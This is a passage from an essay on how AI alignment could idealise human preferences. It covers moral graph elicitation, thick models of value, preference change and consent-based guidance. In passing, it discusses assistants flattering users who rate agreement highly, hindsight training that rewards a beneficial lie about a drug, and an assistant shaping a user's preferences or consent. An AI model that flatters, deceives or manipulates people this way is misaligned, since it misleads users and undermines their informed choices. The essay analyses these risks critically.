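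Blair and colleagues' procedure comes closest to the approval test, because the person decides when their view is settled. But nobody labelled the 50 examples before the conversation, so we can't tell how many judgements changed or whether a friend could have predicted the changes. The timing may also have favoured the reflective system. If a suggestion influenced someone's labels, a reward model that was given the suggestion could predict those labels more easily.

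### Asking which value is wiser

Both methods produce a verdict for one person. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed moral graph elicitation to combine the considered values of many people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which all three helped write, describes the method and builds on it.

A language model begins by interviewing each participant about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks which response the participant prefers and what they would pay attention to in choosing a good one. The method counts a criterion as a value if it matters as more than a means to something else. Some people who started with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up considering whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience and connect the choice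 to her own faith and conscience.

Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a case like this one. The researchers draw each judgement as an arrow between two values and use the resulting graph to find the values that people collectively regard as wisest. The result can differ from a vote. A value that few participants start with, such as connecting the girl with mentors, could rank highest if most of those who start elsewhere think that adopting it would be a gain in wisdom. The method also doesn't count how intensely participants hold a value, since they don't report this.

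The method draws on Charles Taylor's view that people rank desires by worth as well as by strength. Its central question is directly about a difference in authority, and people seem able to answer it. That is some evidence that people think in these terms, but participants could be wrong even if they all agreed that a value is wiser.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is the second half of the approval test, applied to abortion rather than televisions. The figure is impressive for such a divisive subject, but thinking a procedure fair is different from thinking that its result is what one would want after full reflection. People accept the results of elections they lose without concluding that they voted for the wrong candidate.

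Edelman and colleagues warn that when a machine learns values from long conversations, it becomes hard to tell what a user would have reported anyway from what the model suggested and the user accepted. They make this point about other methods, but the interviews also carry this risk. A devout man who starts by citing a commandment and ends by talking about mentors may have found the concern beneath his slogan, or he may have been polite to an interviewer that kept asking for something less blunt. If he sincerely thinks that scripture settles the matter, the method has no obvious place for that view, because it filters out what it classes as ideology.

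### Whether preferences are the wrong thing to idealise

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues make a broader case against representing what people care about as preferences. A preference ranking can reflect a value, an addiction, a fashion or pressure from relatives, and the ranking alone doesn't show which. Researchers have tried to fix this by "laundering" preferences to remove biases and mistakes. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and that no set of preferences settles this. Laundering also can only remove preferences, so it can exclude a gambler's preference for one more bet but can't identify what he cares about instead.

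They propose "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to others. Such a model could distinguish an improvement from a mere change, because a value that improves on another corrects an error or omission in it. When two values conflict, as honesty and tact often do, a third, such as respect for the person one is talking to, might explain when each should come first. This partly answers Watson's challenge to Frankfurt, because the new value is preferred for resolving a conflict that the old ones couldn't.

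The criticism of laundered preferences is largely right, and close to what Enoch asked of subjectivists. But thick models need outside judgements too, since someone has to decide what counts as an error or an omission. A man raised on a code of honour might say that forgiveness omits what a family owes its dead. Edelman and colleagues say their approach restricts the form of values and not their content, and admit that work on it is still mostly theoretical.

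Kanwal and Tran raise a different problem. They review research suggesting that people form many preferences while choosing or answering, rather than recalling them. If asking a question helps create the answer, then a hindsight simulation or reflective dialogue partly creates the preference it measures, and there may be no fixed preference to idealise.

Some of their own evidence suggests that this goes too far. People often come to like an option more because they chose it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Strong preferences seem harder to create by accident. The thirsty drinker is unlikely to say she wants bleach, however the question is asked. Ines's career preference is much more likely to be one that the questions help to create.

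Smart and colleagues classified 53% of the papers they reviewed as treating values as static, which suggests that most research on value learning ignores changes in values. However, their annotators agreed on this question only about half the time, so the figure is unreliable.

Kanwal and Tran would let a machine influence people's preferences within limits. First, a person should endorse what happened when she looks back afterwards. That is the weaker half of the approval test, so a second limit restricts how far and how fast the machine may shift her preferences, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Third, the machine must not make the beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.

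Together these limits work better than any one alone. They would rule out the pill that makes murder seem right and allow the label on the glass of bleach. But a limit on speed doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. It might rule out an evening at the opera that gave someone a lifelong love of it, and allow a slow drift into watching short videos for hours.

Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but often few other plans would. Kanwal and Tran conclude that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until somebody decides which changes count as improvements.

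### Aspirations and consent

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should align AI with what people aspire to, because what people reward in the moment is often worse. For example, users say they want an honest and accurate assistant, but then give higher ratings to one that agrees with them. They also propose a minimum standard, set in advance, that no preference can override. Competence is the goal, and accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law limit how an AI may pursue it. Once an AI meets this standard, it should adapt to people's differing values.

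They consider asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, which is a direct request for an idealised preference. They think this is better than ordinary feedback but that it still makes accuracy depend on what people want. The minimum standard for accuracy should instead depend on something outside preferences, such as whether a forecast came true.

Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. The surveys measured beliefs about how a society works, and people who gave this answer might still hate the practice and prefer fair hiring.

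Kazeev and Phan give two justifications for the floor, and they support different conclusions. The first is that the floor expresses what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. This is again an idealised preference, so Enoch can ask why it should outrank what people reward. The second is that nearly every goal requires accurate beliefs and competent help. This is a better answer because it gives people a reason to value accuracy that doesn't depend on how much they like it. But it works less well for honesty and the rule of law. A man who can get a building permit only by paying a bribe may be better able to achieve his own goals if his assistant helps him pay it, and the reason to refuse is that bribery harms other people.

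They also contrast the floor with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which they describe as "volitional all the way down". If idealised humanity approved of a kindly deception, a machine that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would deceive people, whereas one bound by the floor would not. They add that extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence, and that developers can check these today, unlike the result of extrapolation.

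The point about deception also applies to hindsight training. An evaluator who sees the outcome will approve of a lie that turned out well. For example, if overstating a drug's benefits leads a patient to take it regularly and recover, she might rate the conversation highly. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit rather than a benefit to weigh, so that a good outcome can't justify a lie. A designer who wants to limit informed preferences in this way needs a rule that doesn't come from those preferences.

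In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) leave more of the decision to the user. They want AI to help people flourish, but they see a danger that it will do so on the developer's terms. They therefore distinguish guidance that people consent to from guidance that experts impose. One user may authorise an assistant to help her align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, while another may prefer an assistant that just follows instructions.

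An assistant can be designed to let users choose to be guided. A smoker who asks his assistant to talk him out of buying cigarettes has given one of his wants priority over another, and the assistant doesn't need a theory of value to respect that. Requiring an actual request is also stricter than requiring only the hypothetical endorsement that Anthropic's constitution accepts.

Consent has the usual limits of an actual preference. The smoker may have agreed without knowing how persistent the assistant would be, and at midnight he may want to withdraw. Laukkonen and colleagues say that users should keep the capacity to decide what the system pursues, but the same user set the goal in the morning and wants a cigarette at midnight. He could decide in advance which preference the assistant should follow, but he would need to do so before it had spent months influencing what he wants. Otherwise,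 the assistant might have partly shaped his consent.
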